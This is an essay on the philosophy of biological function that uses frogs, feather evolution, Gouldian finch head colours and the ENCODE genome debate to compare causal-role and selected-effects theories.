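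Indeterminacy explains rather well why philosophers have long disagreed about the frog without finding any fact about frogs that would settle the matter. But if we accept it, we can no longer use the theory to determine whether a pellet fools the frog, which was the question that made the example interesting. The problem would be much more serious if our own thoughts were indeterminate in the same way, but Bergman thinks there are good reasons to suppose that they are not.

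### Choosing a capacity

A causal-role theorist can give the mechanism more than one function, depending on which of the frog's capacities is being explained. Its function is to signal small, dark, moving things if the capacity is hitting small moving targets, and to signal food if the capacity is feeding itself in a pond. Cummins requires a part to be able to do whatever its function is, and a frog's eye can't tell a fly from a good imitation, so the second description works only if the containing system includes a pond where most small moving things are edible. Craver similarly describes the heart's function both narrowly, as contracting, and more broadly, as distributing oxygen.

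On Cummins's account, the function of the frog's visual system depends on which capacity a researcher wants to explain. Researchers usually know this already. Someone recording from the optic nerve wants to know how the eye processes an image, while someone studying why frogs in a polluted pond are starving wants to know how they find food. But the choice also determines whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake, since the snap succeeds at hitting a target but fails at feeding the frog. Fodor objected to functions that depend on how we choose to describe the frog, and Cummins's functions openly do. That is acceptable in an explanation of how frogs catch things, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the frog to be right or wrong regardless of what its observers are studying.

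A theorist could try to remove the choice between candidate functions by counting only contributions to the animal's own goals, such as survival and reproduction. Gualtiero Piccinini combines a goal-contribution theory with an account of what sensory signals represent. But detecting small moving things, catching insects and digesting them each contribute to a frog's survival today, just as they did for its ancestors, so the same candidates remain.

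## Feathers: old traits put to new uses

The ancestors of birds benefited from feathers in different ways at different times. Feathers now keep birds warm, help them attract mates and help them fly, but feathers existed long before any bird flew. If a function is an effect that selection favoured in the past, the function we assign to feathers depends on which period we consider.

### Feathers before flight

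Biologists used to treat feathers as the defining feature of birds. As Xu and Barrett explain in *The origin and early evolution of feathers* (2025), the feather impressions around the skeleton of *Archaeopteryx* were enough to establish it as the earliest known bird, and early accounts closely linked the origins of feathers, birds and flight. From the late 1990s, palaeontologists described a series of flightless feathered dinosaurs from China.

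Xu and Barrett distinguish four stages of feather evolution among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes birds. The simplest feathers were single filaments. Branched feathers came next, followed by feathers with a flat vane on either side of a central shaft. Feathers with one vane narrower than the other, like the flight feathers of living birds, came last but still appeared before birds did.

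It is harder to say what the early feathers were for. Xu and Barrett think the single filaments most likely served for insulation, camouflage or display, perhaps more than one of these. They tentatively suggest that flight began around the origin of the pennaraptorans, the theropods with vaned feathers, because long arms and changes in the brain appeared at about the same point. The evidence that feathers came before flight is very strong, but nobody knows whether they were used for insulation before display.

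Some of the evidence for early display comes from pterosaurs, flying reptiles related to the dinosaurs. *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers* (Cincotta and colleagues, 2022) reports on the melanosomes of a Brazilian pterosaur, the tiny packets of pigment that help colour skin and feathers. Their shapes differed between the skin and each type of feather, which suggests that its feathers varied in colour. Earlier pterosaur finds had only uniform melanosomes, which had favoured the view that the first feathers were mainly for warmth.

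But a pterosaur's colours are evidence about the first dinosaur feathers only if both groups inherited feathers from a common ancestor. Cockx, Benton and Keating (2025), in *Estimating Ancestral States of Complex Characters*, tested this with 63 combinations of evolutionary model and dated family tree. Only seven indicated a feathered ancestor, and five of those results were highly uncertain. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cellular structure of dinosaur scales reveals retention of reptile-type skin*, favour a single origin because feathers in the different groups have similar structures. A single origin would make feathers about 245 million years old, while separate origins could make true feathers more than 40 million years younger.

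Vaned feathers may also have had a use before flight. *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* (2024) describes work with a robot modelled on *Caudipteryx*, a dinosaur with small "proto-wings". The researchers propose that such animals startled prey out of hiding with their wings and then chased it.

Two papers from 2026 make a neat sequence from warmth to display to flight look less likely. *A new feathered dinosaur from Early Cretaceous of northern China* (Xu, 2026) describes an animal with a skeleton about 34 centimetres long and about sixteen tail feathers, each roughly four times as long as its thigh bone and a little like a peacock's plumes. It also had the largest feathered wings, for its size, of any known pennaraptoran outside the bird lineage. *Hyperelongate ornamental tail feathers in a new early Cretaceous enantiornithine bird* (Clark, O'Connor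 and colleagues, 2026) reports ornamental feathers in an early bird too, so display seems to have continued alongside flight.

In *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China Could Rewrite The Evolution of Flight*, Cockerill (2026) reports that the flight-related features of the newly described *Norellraptor* and its relatives, the microraptors, evolved in a different order from those of birds. The researchers who described *Norellraptor* infer that flight arose at least twice, though a single fossil can't settle this. Researchers also disagree about how well microraptors flew. Cockerill reports that *Norellraptor* could probably fly, while the Field Museum (2026) quotes the palaeontologist Jingmai O'Connor as saying that microraptors probably only glided, like flying squirrels.

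### Spandrels and exaptations

In 1979, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists were too quick to assume that selection had built each useful trait for its present use. They compared such traits to the spaces beneath the domes of St Mark's in Venice. The domes rest on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space. Resting a dome on arches in this way always creates these spaces, but mosaics of the four evangelists fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had put the spaces there to hold the mosaics.

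Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels and argued that organisms have similar by-products. (Architects call the spaces at St Mark's pendentives. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that "spandrel" can cover any space left over.)

A spandrel can later become useful, but biologists had no word for a useful trait that selection had not built for its current use. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed calling such a trait an "exaptation", whether it had evolved for another use or for none before organisms co-opted it. They reserved "adaptation" for traits that selection built for their current role.

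The black heron of Africa uses its wings, which were selected for flight, to fish as well. It stands in shallow water and spreads them forward like an umbrella, which shades the surface and helps it see fish. Its wings seem no different from those of closely related species that don't fish this way, so selection has apparently not reshaped them for shading. The wings are therefore an exaptation for fishing. The habit of spreading them seems to be inherited, and Gould and Vrba count it as an adaptation.

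Snails illustrate how a by-product can become useful. Some shells leave a hollow called the umbilicus as they coil around an axis, and certain snails brood their eggs in it. On Gould's account, the hollow results from the way the shell grows, and snails came to use it later.

Gould and Vrba also cite Darwin's example of the sutures in a young mammal's skull, the joints between bones that have not yet fused. Sutures help the head pass through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too. Darwin concluded that sutures had not evolved to help with birth. This is good evidence that sutures had a different origin, but weaker evidence that they began with no use, since they may always have helped skulls grow.

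A trait's present use is easily mistaken for its original one. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk could think of no other purpose for the females' anatomy and suggested that it had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed that it was a by-product of high levels of male hormones, which selection had favoured because they made females large and dominant. A 1979 study had found similar levels of these hormones in the blood of male and female spotted hyenas. In the two related species that the researchers compared, females had lower levels than males, were not dominant and had no such genitals. Gould and Vrba admitted, however, that selection could have favoured the genitals instead, with large size as the by-product, and the hormone levels fit that explanation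 too.

Gould and Vrba wanted to reserve the word "function" for what an adaptation does, and to call the useful consequence of an exaptation an "effect". On this usage, if feathers first evolved for warmth, flight is an effect of their basic design. It is a function only of features that selection added later to improve flight. Biologists haven't generally followed this advice. Xu and Barrett, for example, list flight among the "vital functions" of feathers, along with waterproofing and nest construction.

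### From first benefit to vestige

For a selected-effects theorist, whether a co-opted use is a function depends on how selection acted after the co-option. Griffiths (1993) and Godfrey-Smith (1994) both argued that only recent selection counts, and *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) quotes their definitions. Godfrey-Smith defines a trait's function as the effect that helped the systems containing past instances of the trait and that explains why selection favoured it in the recent past. Griffiths's definition refers to the last "evolutionarily significant" period, which is long enough for a trait to have started to degenerate if it had become useless.

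One reason for looking only at recent history is that a trait's original use may not be its present function. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs that some eels use to stun prey with electricity may have begun as sense organs. Godfrey-Smith also wanted to respect Niko Tinbergen's distinction between what a behaviour is for and how it evolved. On the recent-history theory, a trait's functions explain why it has lasted, which is only part of its evolutionary history.

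In a hypothetical example, some small dinosaurs have feathers on their arms because feathers kept their ancestors warm. They start climbing trees, and the feathers happen to slow their falls. Later their descendants glide, then fly, then settle on an island where flying no longer helps them. The table shows whether slowing falls, and later flying, is a function of the feathers under each theory.

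| Stage | Gould and Vrba | Recent-history theory | Selected effects with no time limit | Causal-role theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feathers first slow a fall | no, an effect | no | no | yes |
| Selection maintains the feathers because they slow falls | no, still an effect | yes | yes | yes |
| Selection reshapes the feathers for flight | yes for the new features, no for the old | yes | yes | yes |
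| Flight stopped helping long ago | no | no | yes | yes, if the feathers still contribute to an ability to fly |

When the feathers first slow a fall, they have no new selected function, just as the first instance of a new trait has none. Slowing falls would become a function sooner on Buller's weak theory than on theories that require selection. If slowing a fall helped one animal survive and breed, it could already be a function of the feathers its offspring inherit. On the causal-role theory, the feathers have the function as soon as they help explain how the animal lands safely, even if landing safely never affects how many offspring it has.

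The disagreement at the next stage matters most for Gould and Vrba's proposal. Suppose the climate warms, so that the animals no longer need insulation, but those with sparse arm feathers fall harder and leave fewer offspring. Selection against sparse feathers then keeps the feathers as they are. Gould and Vrba would still call slowing falls an effect, since selection didn't build the feathers for it. But these animals still have arm feathers because the feathers slow their falls. If functions are supposed to explain why a trait is there, slowing falls seems to be a function.

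Selection may then favour a change, such as a vane that is narrower on one side and works better in the air. Gould and Vrba call such a change a secondary adaptation, and they agree that it has a function. Their molecular example is lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria. In the ancestors of mammals, a duplicate of the lysozyme gene changed until its protein helped to make milk sugar. That is now the protein's function, while lysozyme itself still kills bacteria.

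The island birds show why a time limit is attractive. Selection once favoured their wings for flight, so on a definition without a time limit, such as Neander's, flight would remain a function of the wings however long the birds had lived without flying. The ancestors of ostriches also flew, so every healthy ostrich would have wings that couldn't perform that function. But biologists call a trait that has lost its old use vestigial, and they usually regard vestigial traits as standard examples of traits without a function.

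On Griffiths's theory, a trait can be vestigial with respect to one use but not another. An ostrich's wings are vestigial with respect to flight, but they may still have a function in courtship if selection has recently maintained them for display. Griffiths calls a trait that has lost all its functions a "vestige simpliciter". The sightless eyes of some cave fish might be an example, unless they do something else, such as help the head to develop.

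The causal-role theory gives the right answer about ostriches more simply, because their wings don't contribute to any ability to fly. It differs from the recent-history theory about the island birds while they can still fly. On the causal-role theory, their wings keep the function for as long as they contribute to flying, even if flying has been useless for a million years, whereas on the recent-history theory they lose it once selection has stopped favouring flight for long enough.

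### How recent is recent?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that theories based on past selection are too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function, and many don't think the recent-history theory has solved the problem. Godfrey-Smith's "recent past" is vague, but Griffiths's period is better defined because it depends on how quickly mutations could supply versions of the trait that don't work.

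Suppose each animal in a species has two copies of a gene that its flight feathers need, and mutation damages one copy in 100,000 per generation. A population of 10,000 breeding animals has 20,000 copies, so a newly damaged one appears about once every five generations. In a population of 100, one appears about once every 500 generations. Chance eliminates most damaged copies even when the trait is useless, so degeneration takes far longer than either figure suggests. Because the wait for a new damaged copy depends on population size, no fixed number of years would suit every species.

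This leaves some vagueness, because Griffiths speaks of "sufficient" variants and "significant" degeneration. That seems harmless. An organ becomes vestigial gradually, so it would be surprising if a good theory gave an exact date for the end of its function. The practical difficulty is greater, since biologists rarely know past mutation rates and population sizes. Someone studying island birds might have to leave open whether flight was still a function of their wings.

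### Useful traits without rivals

Schwartz raises a more serious objection, which resembles Buller's objection to the strong theory. A useful trait may not have competed with any worse variants recently, and selection itself may have made such variants rare. When a trait matters a great deal, selection tends to favour development that produces it reliably despite mutations, a process called canalisation. Schwartz cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits most important to fitness varied least.

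Even when rivals do appear, selection may remove them because of a different effect from the one in question. For example, a mutation might make a bird's feathers worse both for flying and for keeping chicks warm. If every chick with the mutation dies of cold before it leaves the nest, selection maintains the normal feathers because they keep chicks warm, even though adult birds need them to fly.

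Schwartz gives a real example of how hard it can be to tell which effect matters. Researchers thought that the mouse gene *Syk* was important in the development of B cells, a type of immune cell. When they bred mice without the gene to confirm this, most died before or soon after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain *Syk* for what it does in the embryo rather than in the immune system.

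Godfrey-Smith accepts that many claims about functions will be false if traits persist mainly through inertia, and says that "there is no avoiding risks of this sort". Schwartz replies that requiring recent selection makes the risk much larger. Biologists can often be more confident that selection shaped a trait long ago than that it has maintained the trait since. This difficulty is partly due to limited evidence, but better evidence wouldn't solve the problem that canalisation creates. If a trait were so important that development came to protect it from almost every mutation, it could lose its function because of that protection.

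Griffiths partly answers this, because his definition also counts selection that would have occurred if the mutation rate had not fallen below the expected rate. This covers a population that has had unusually few mutations. Whether it covers canalisation, where mutations occur at the usual rate but no longer affect the trait, is less clear. He could say that the significant period is longer for such a trait, since useless versions would take longer to appear. But a longer period could make the theory count old uses it was meant to exclude.

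Under Schwartz's own solution, the "Continuing Usefulness" account, a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and if producing that effect has recently helped organisms survive and reproduce. Flight is therefore not a function of an ostrich's feathers, but it is a function of a swift's, even if no swift has inherited worse feathers in the past million years.

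This works well for traits that selection once modified, but less well for a by-product that never competed with an alternative. If every snail with a certain kind of shell has always had an umbilicus, there was never any selection for having one, even if it protected many eggs. A selected-effects theorist could say that the function belongs to the habit of laying eggs in the umbilicus, since some snails may have laid theirs elsewhere and lost more of them. Buller's weak theory gives the umbilicus itself the function. So does the causal-role theory, if we want to explain how the snails protect their eggs.

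### Is almost every adaptation an exaptation?

Few complex traits began with the use they have now. Napoli, Fabbri and colleagues found in *Reorganization of the theropod wrist preceded the origin of avian flight* that the wrist changed before birds flew, although one of the bones involved now helps to steady the wingtip. If an exaptation is any useful trait that evolved for something else, nearly every adaptation seems to be one, and the word no longer identifies a special group of traits.

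Gould and Vrba accept that most complex traits are mixtures of exaptations and adaptations. In four-legged animals, they treat the basic arrangement of the limb bones as an exaptation for walking on land, and many later changes to the bones' shapes and muscles as adaptations for it. The same trait can therefore be classified differently depending on which of its features we ask about. A feather's filaments may be an exaptation for flight, and its lopsided vane an adaptation for it. The distinction is still useful for reconstructing how feathers evolved, provided the fossils can show which feature came first and what it did.

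Gould and Vrba's usage is a poor guide to functions, though. A bird needs both the filaments and the lopsided vane to fly, and selection may act against damage to either. On their usage, flight would be a function of the vane's shape but only an effect of the filaments that make up the vane. On the recent-history theory, flight is a function of both if selection has recently maintained both for flight, whatever the filaments did for the first animals that had them.

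## The Gouldian finch: whether a function explains why a trait exists

On the recent-history theory, flight is a function of a bird's feathers because flight helps explain why birds still have them. Selected-effects theorists regard this link between what a trait is for and why it exists as their theory's main advantage over its rivals. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that the link holds only if selection pressures stay fixed while the trait spreads. Griffiths, a co-author, had defended a selected-effects theory in 1993.

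Millikan, Neander and others word their definitions differently, so Christie and colleagues combine them into one. A version of a trait has a certain effect as its function if four conditions hold:

1. Some ancestral populations also contained other versions of the trait.
2. Having this version made some ancestors more likely to produce the effect than those with other versions.
3. Producing the effect gave some of these ancestors more offspring than they would have had with another version.
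4. The resulting selection influenced how common this version is today.

Zebra stripes satisfy all four conditions if biting flies always prefer plain coats. Striped zebras then gradually replace plain ones, and "stripes are for deterring flies" is a fair summary of why zebras have stripes.

Suppose the flies can evolve too. Each fly specialises in either striped or plain animals, and the more common a pattern is, the more a fly gains by specialising in it. When stripes first appear, most of the mammals the flies feed on are plain, so stripes deter flies only because they are rare. If striped animals became the majority, the flies would switch to them and stripes would attract bites. If the flies fed only on zebras and both species evolved at similar speeds, stripes could alternate between common and rare, and would increase bites about half the time.

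Christie and colleagues, who don't claim that this happened to zebras, object that stripes get the same function in both cases although the explanations are quite different. Someone who knew only that stripes deter flies would expect striped zebras to take over, but in the second case they might never do so. A selected-effects theorist can't avoid this objection by saying that stripes have the function of being rare, because a foal inherits its mother's stripes but not their rarity.

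### Why a quarter of the birds might be red

Selection is frequency-dependent when a trait's advantage depends on how common the trait is. Christie and colleagues' main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which usually has either a black or a red head. Red-headed birds produce more testosterone and stress hormones, and they drive black-headed birds away from the holes where both kinds nest. But when red-headed birds are common, they often come into conflict with each other, which leaves them less time and energy for their young. Black-headed birds fight less and put more effort into parenting.

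Black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one in the wild. In *Genetics and evidence for balancing selection of a sex-linked colour polymorphism*, Kim, Jackson and colleagues (2019) report that 126 of 161 birds sampled from one wild population had black heads and 35, or about 22 percent, had red.

Kokko, Griffith and Pryke (2014), in *The hawk-dove game in a sexually reproducing species*, presented the finches as a real-life case of a model that biologists had long used without a clear example of inherited "hawks" and "doves". In it, animals meet in random pairs and compete for something worth V offspring. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of V. Two doves get V/2 each. Two hawks fight, and one of them suffers a loss C. Each hawk is equally likely to win and equally likely to suffer the loss, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

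If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk meets another hawk with probability p and a dove with probability 1 − p. The average payoffs are:

- for a hawk, p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- for a dove, (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (V − pC)/2. This is zero when p = V/C, so at that share hawks and doves do equally well. The difference is positive when hawks are rarer than this, so they increase, and negative when they are more common, so they decline. The population therefore returns to V/C after a small disturbance, provided that C is greater than V. If C is less than V, hawks always do better and doves disappear.

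With V = 1 and C = 4, the equilibrium share of hawks is 25 percent. These values are illustrative, since nobody has fitted them to the finches.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff | What happens to hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.45 | increase |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 | stay level |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | decline |

It is less certain that this game explains why wild birds have both head colours. Kim and colleagues analysed the DNA around the gene region that controls head colour and concluded that selection has probably kept both colours in the population for a long time. They think frequency dependence may be the reason, but they also suggest that redness may help males and harm females. Females of both colours prefer red males, so red heads may also have spread by attracting mates.

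### What "winning nest holes" leaves out

If the hawk-dove account is right, then under the four conditions the red-heads' high hormone levels have the function of defeating rivals for nest holes, and the black-heads' lower levels have the function of saving resources for their young. Christie and colleagues don't dispute either function, but they deny that "to win nest holes" explains why the red-headed type makes up a quarter of the population, or why it hasn't replaced the black-headed type altogether.

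Suppose that V stays at 1 in the model and only C, the harm from fighting, changes. Hawks make up 10 percent of the population if C is 10, 25 percent if C is 4, and all of it if C is less than 1. Aggression has the same function in all three populations, so we can't tell them apart by its function. We also need to know how much hawks lose when they meet each other, which the definition leaves out because it covers only the occasions when aggression was beneficial.

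A selected-effects theorist could say that functions explain only why a trait exists at all. Christie and colleagues reply that this doesn't work well for the finches either. In some of Kokko, Griffith and Pryke's models, red-heads can take nests from black-heads but can't raise enough young to sustain a population by themselves. If they drove out the black-heads, their own numbers would collapse, so red-heads exist partly because black-heads still do.

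Christie and colleagues also describe a history in which the red-headed type seems to have no function. Red-heads settle an empty region with plenty of nest holes, so they rarely need to fight. Later a few black-heads arrive and multiply, and the share of red-heads falls from 100 percent until it reaches equilibrium. Red-heads are less fit than black-heads throughout the decline and equally fit at the end. The third condition is never met, so winning nest holes isn't their function, although selection produces the same mixture of birds as in the previous case.

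Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, answers that selection can maintain a trait without ever having made it more common. If red-heads at equilibrium stopped winning nest holes, selection would soon eliminate them. This seems right, but it compares red-heads with imaginary red-heads that can't win, whereas the third condition compares them with black-heads.

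But real populations don't stay exactly at equilibrium. Kim and colleagues estimated that their population had about 300 adults, and in a population of that size chance could easily move the share of red-heads by two or three percentage points in a generation. Whenever the share fell below equilibrium, red-heads would be fitter and selection would raise their share again. So even on the original definition, they would probably acquire the function soon after the decline ended.

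### Good years and droughts

Selection pressures can also change for reasons unrelated to how common a trait is. Some annual plants produce seeds that germinate in different years. Suppose every seedling survives in a good year and dies in a drought. A plant whose seeds all germinate the next year does best if that year is good, but one drought ends its line. A plant half of whose seeds germinate a year later does less well at first but still has seeds left after the drought.

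Christie and colleagues give a numerical example of this trade-off, which biologists call bet-hedging. One type has a relative output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a cautious type has 0.71 in both. If good and bad years are equally common, the first type has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.71. But reproduction compounds from year to year, so over one good and one bad year the first type multiplies by 0.5 and the cautious type by 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.504. After a century split equally between good and bad years, the cautious type has about one and a half times as many descendants as the first.

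Millikan explains how a trait performs its function by describing the conditions in which it succeeded in the past. Christie and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for the seeds. Describing only good years leaves out why any seeds remained to germinate, and describing only droughts leaves out how the plants reproduced. A better answer is to assign the function to the parent plant's tendency to spread germination over several years, rather than to the individual seed. That tendency succeeded over runs of good and bad years, so the explanation can include both.

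### How much a function has to explain

Eight commentaries accompanied Christie and colleagues' article (Matthewson and Lean, 2022, *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*). In his reply, Okasha accepts that a trait's function doesn't fully explain why the trait exists, but points out that this is true in simple cases too. To explain fully why zebras have stripes, we would also have to describe the ancestral population, the genes involved and the variety of coats selection acted on. Okasha thinks the theory only needs to let us work out a trait's function from its complete history, even though we can't work out the history from the function.

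Garson similarly says in a later article that a function is part of the causal explanation of why a trait's frequency is above zero. His example is the ruff, a wading bird with three kinds of male. One kind looks like a female and makes up only about 1 percent of males, yet he thinks its unusual features have functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in his 2022 reply that Christie and colleagues had mistaken what functions are supposed to explain. Philosophers have debated for two thousand years how a thing's purpose could help to cause it, and in that debate citing a partial or recent contribution to fitness is often enough.

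These replies are convincing about the finches. "They win nest holes" is a poor answer to "Why are a quarter of them red?" but a reasonable first answer to "Why are there still aggressive finches, when aggression harms them so much?"

Christie and colleagues anticipated this reply and argued that it concedes too much. If a function only has to be relevant to why a trait exists, they say, even the heart's thump might count as a function, because doctors with stethoscopes have saved many lives. This objection is weak, because the other conditions still apply. For the thump to meet them, people with quieter hearts would have to have left fewer descendants because doctors couldn't hear their hearts.

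Their other, stronger objection is that on self-maintenance accounts such as that of Mossio and colleagues, pumping also helps to explain why a heart exists, since it keeps the animal alive and the heart supplied with oxygen. Selected-effects theorists can answer that this explains why one heart lasts, not why animals have this kind of heart rather than another. This answer still gives selected-effects functions a distinctive explanatory role, but it is a narrower claim than that functions explain why traits exist. It also gives less support to philosophers who want only selected-effects functions to determine what counts as a disease or a mistaken thought.

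The finches pose no such difficulty for a causal-role theorist, since Cummins never held that functions explain why a part is there. A red-head's aggression has the function of winning nest holes, relative to the bird's capacity to breed. It also has the function of harming other red-heads, relative to the population's capacity to keep both colours.

### Populations that never settle

Okasha thinks selected-effects theory works where frequency-dependent selection leads to a stable equilibrium, because each animal then does as well as it can, given what the others are doing. He sees a more serious problem in populations that never reach such an equilibrium. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, defend large territories and beat blue males, who defend smaller ones. Blue males beat yellow males, who look like females and sneak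 matings in other males' territories. But yellow males beat orange ones. Sinervo and Lively reported in 1996 that the frequencies of the three types rose and fell in turn.

At any time, most of these males are using a strategy that selection is acting against, so Okasha doubts that the strategies have functions. The theory implies that they do, because each strategy succeeded for some reason when it was increasing. He adds that when orange males are declining, their past success need not help explain how common they are. But it does help explain why there are any left, since a type that only ever declined would have disappeared. If that is all a function has to explain, the lizards are less of a problem for the theory than he suggests. Requiring a strategy to be useful now to have a function would be worse, because its function would then come and go with the cycle.

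The dispute also affects theories that use functions to explain what signals mean. Christie and colleagues argue that frequency dependence is unavoidable in signalling, because an animal gains nothing by giving alarm calls unless others respond to them, or by listening for calls if no others make them. Okasha replies that callers and listeners often reach a stable equilibrium. In the simplest model, with two equally likely situations, two signals and two responses, reliable signalling always evolves. With three or more of each, a population can get stuck using one signal for several situations. Shea, another commentator, thinks a theory of representation needs functions only to pick out the outcomes that selection has stabilised, and that selected effects can do this even at complicated equilibria.

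### What development adds

Okasha also considers a version of the game in which each animal inherits a probability of acting like a hawk, rather than the aggression itself. An animal could then be aggressive although, by chance, none of its direct ancestors ever was. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* raise the same problem. In some species, the young grow small protective "neck-teeth" only if they detect chemicals from predators. A flea might grow neck-teeth although none of its ancestors did, and a definition that requires ancestors with neck-teeth would then give the flea's neck-teeth no function. Okasha proposes looking at what neck-teeth did for any members of the ancestral population with the same genes, whether or not they were the flea's own ancestors.

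The flea inherits a way of developing that produces neck-teeth in some conditions and not in others. In *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, Rama (2025) argues that selected-effects theorists can't explain why traits exist if they treat selection by the environment as the only source of adaptation. Organisms develop their traits anew in every generation, so development helps explain why a trait persists as well as how it began. Rama adds that some traits may be neither selected nor accidental, because an organism built in a certain way couldn't exist without them.

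The gene region that Kim and colleagues identified in Gouldian finches probably controls a neighbouring gene, *follistatin*, which may in turn affect many others. If the same region influences both colour and aggression, development explains why the birds that win nest holes have red heads. Selection for aggression could then have spread the colour too, just as selection for a warm coat could make polar bears' coats heavier. In that case, winning nest holes would be a function of the birds' hormone levels but not of their red feathers.

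Selected-effects theorists can accept all this if they claim, as Okasha and Garson do, that a trait's function only partly explains why the trait exists. Rama explicitly limits the criticism to those who think selection fully explains why a trait exists. But Rama also proposes reversing the usual order, so that organisms first develop traits that do something for them and selection follows from these functions. This would allow the first useful instance of a trait to have a function, which most selected-effects theories deny. Rama admits the proposal is underdeveloped, and it would still need a way to distinguish a new function from a lucky benefit before selection has had time to act.

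## The human genome: how much is functional, and whether biology needs two concepts

Geneticists can often detect what a stretch of DNA does without knowing whether selection ever favoured it for doing so. This led to a public argument in 2012, when the ENCODE project (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) announced that about 80 percent of the human genome was functional. Many biologists had believed for decades that most of it was "junk", DNA that does nothing for the person who carries it.

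One reason for that belief is that the amount of DNA in an animal's cells has little to do with how complex the animal is. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) quotes the geneticist Susumu Ohno, who pointed out in 1972 that lungfish and salamanders can have 36 times as much DNA as we do. The Japanese pufferfish has one-eighth as much as we do, but roughly the same number of genes for making proteins. Anyone who thinks people need nearly all their DNA has to explain why a lungfish needs so much more and a pufferfish so much less.

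### How ENCODE reached 80 percent

The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted a segment of DNA as functional if it encodes a product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". The researchers looked for these signatures in 147 types of cell. They sequenced RNA, which cells make by copying, or transcribing, DNA. They also mapped where proteins attach to DNA, including transcription factors, which help turn genes on and off. Finally, they mapped stretches of DNA open enough for an enzyme to cut and chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around.

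| What ENCODE counted | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| At least one signature of any kind | 80.4% |
| DNA that cells copy into RNA | 62% |
| DNA with many marked histones | 56.1% |
| Everything except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open DNA, or regions where proteins attach | 19.4% |
| The precise sites that proteins seem to touch | 8.5% |
| Sequences that code for proteins | 1.2% |

The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 80.4 percent. A base (one "letter" of DNA) counted towards the total if it had at least one signature in at least one cell type.

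The tests were also rather coarse. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, explain that a test for an attached protein picks out several hundred bases, although the protein usually recognises only 6 to 15 of them. Many of the RNA molecules were also very rare. In the class of RNA whose abundance researchers could estimate, about 70 percent of the DNA that produced it yielded less than roughly one molecule per cell.

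The 2012 paper was more careful than some of the publicity. It said that some of the elements were probably "neutral", with no effect on fitness, but also that its percentages must underestimate the functional share, since the project had not tested every type of cell.

Kellis and other ENCODE scientists wrote two years later that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". They thought the project's maps mattered far more than any estimate of how much of the genome was functional. The project later narrowed its definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) requires a biochemical activity to have a "mechanistic role" in regulating genes or the genome. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes nearly a million stretches of human DNA as "candidate" elements that may help regulate genes.

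### What evolution has conserved

Mutations occur throughout the genome, but animals with harmful ones leave fewer descendants. DNA where mutations do harm therefore tends to stay the same, while differences between species build up elsewhere. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calls this a survivorship bias. Biologists can use it to estimate how much of the genome matters by lining up the genomes of many species and looking for bases that have changed less than expected.

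In 2012 the ENCODE Project Consortium cited estimates that selection has conserved 3 to 8 percent of the human genome. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) raised the figure to about 13 percent, using a much larger comparison, of 240 placental mammals. Only 3.5 percent of bases individually passed a strict test for conservation, so biologists have a better idea of how much DNA is conserved than of which bases are. With a looser threshold, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) found that 7.1 percent of bases were conserved across mammals and 3.1 percent across primates. Conserved bases are harder to recognise in primates, because primates are closely related and even their useless DNA has had less time to diverge, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they need less of their DNA.

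This method misses some useful DNA. It can't detect DNA that became useful only in humans, because there is no other species to compare. Kellis and colleagues cite studies of variation among living people that suggest selection has recently preserved a further 4 to 11 percent of the genome. The method can also miss short sites where proteins attach, because a site can disappear from one place while another with the same use arises nearby. But even adding the full 11 percent to the 13 percent conserved across mammals gives 24 percent, far below 80 percent.

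Some DNA may matter only because it is present, whatever its sequence. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, call this "indifferent DNA". It might keep two other sequences the right distance apart, or add bulk that affects the size of the cell's nucleus. Changing its letters does no harm, so its sequence doesn't look conserved, but deleting it would be harmful. When researchers removed about 2.4 million bases from the mouse genome, the mice matched their normal littermates in growth, reproduction and lifespan. Graur and colleagues conclude that the missing DNA was junk. The experiment is good evidence about those stretches, but they make up less than a thousandth of the mouse genome, and a laboratory might not reveal a small disadvantage that would matter in the wild.

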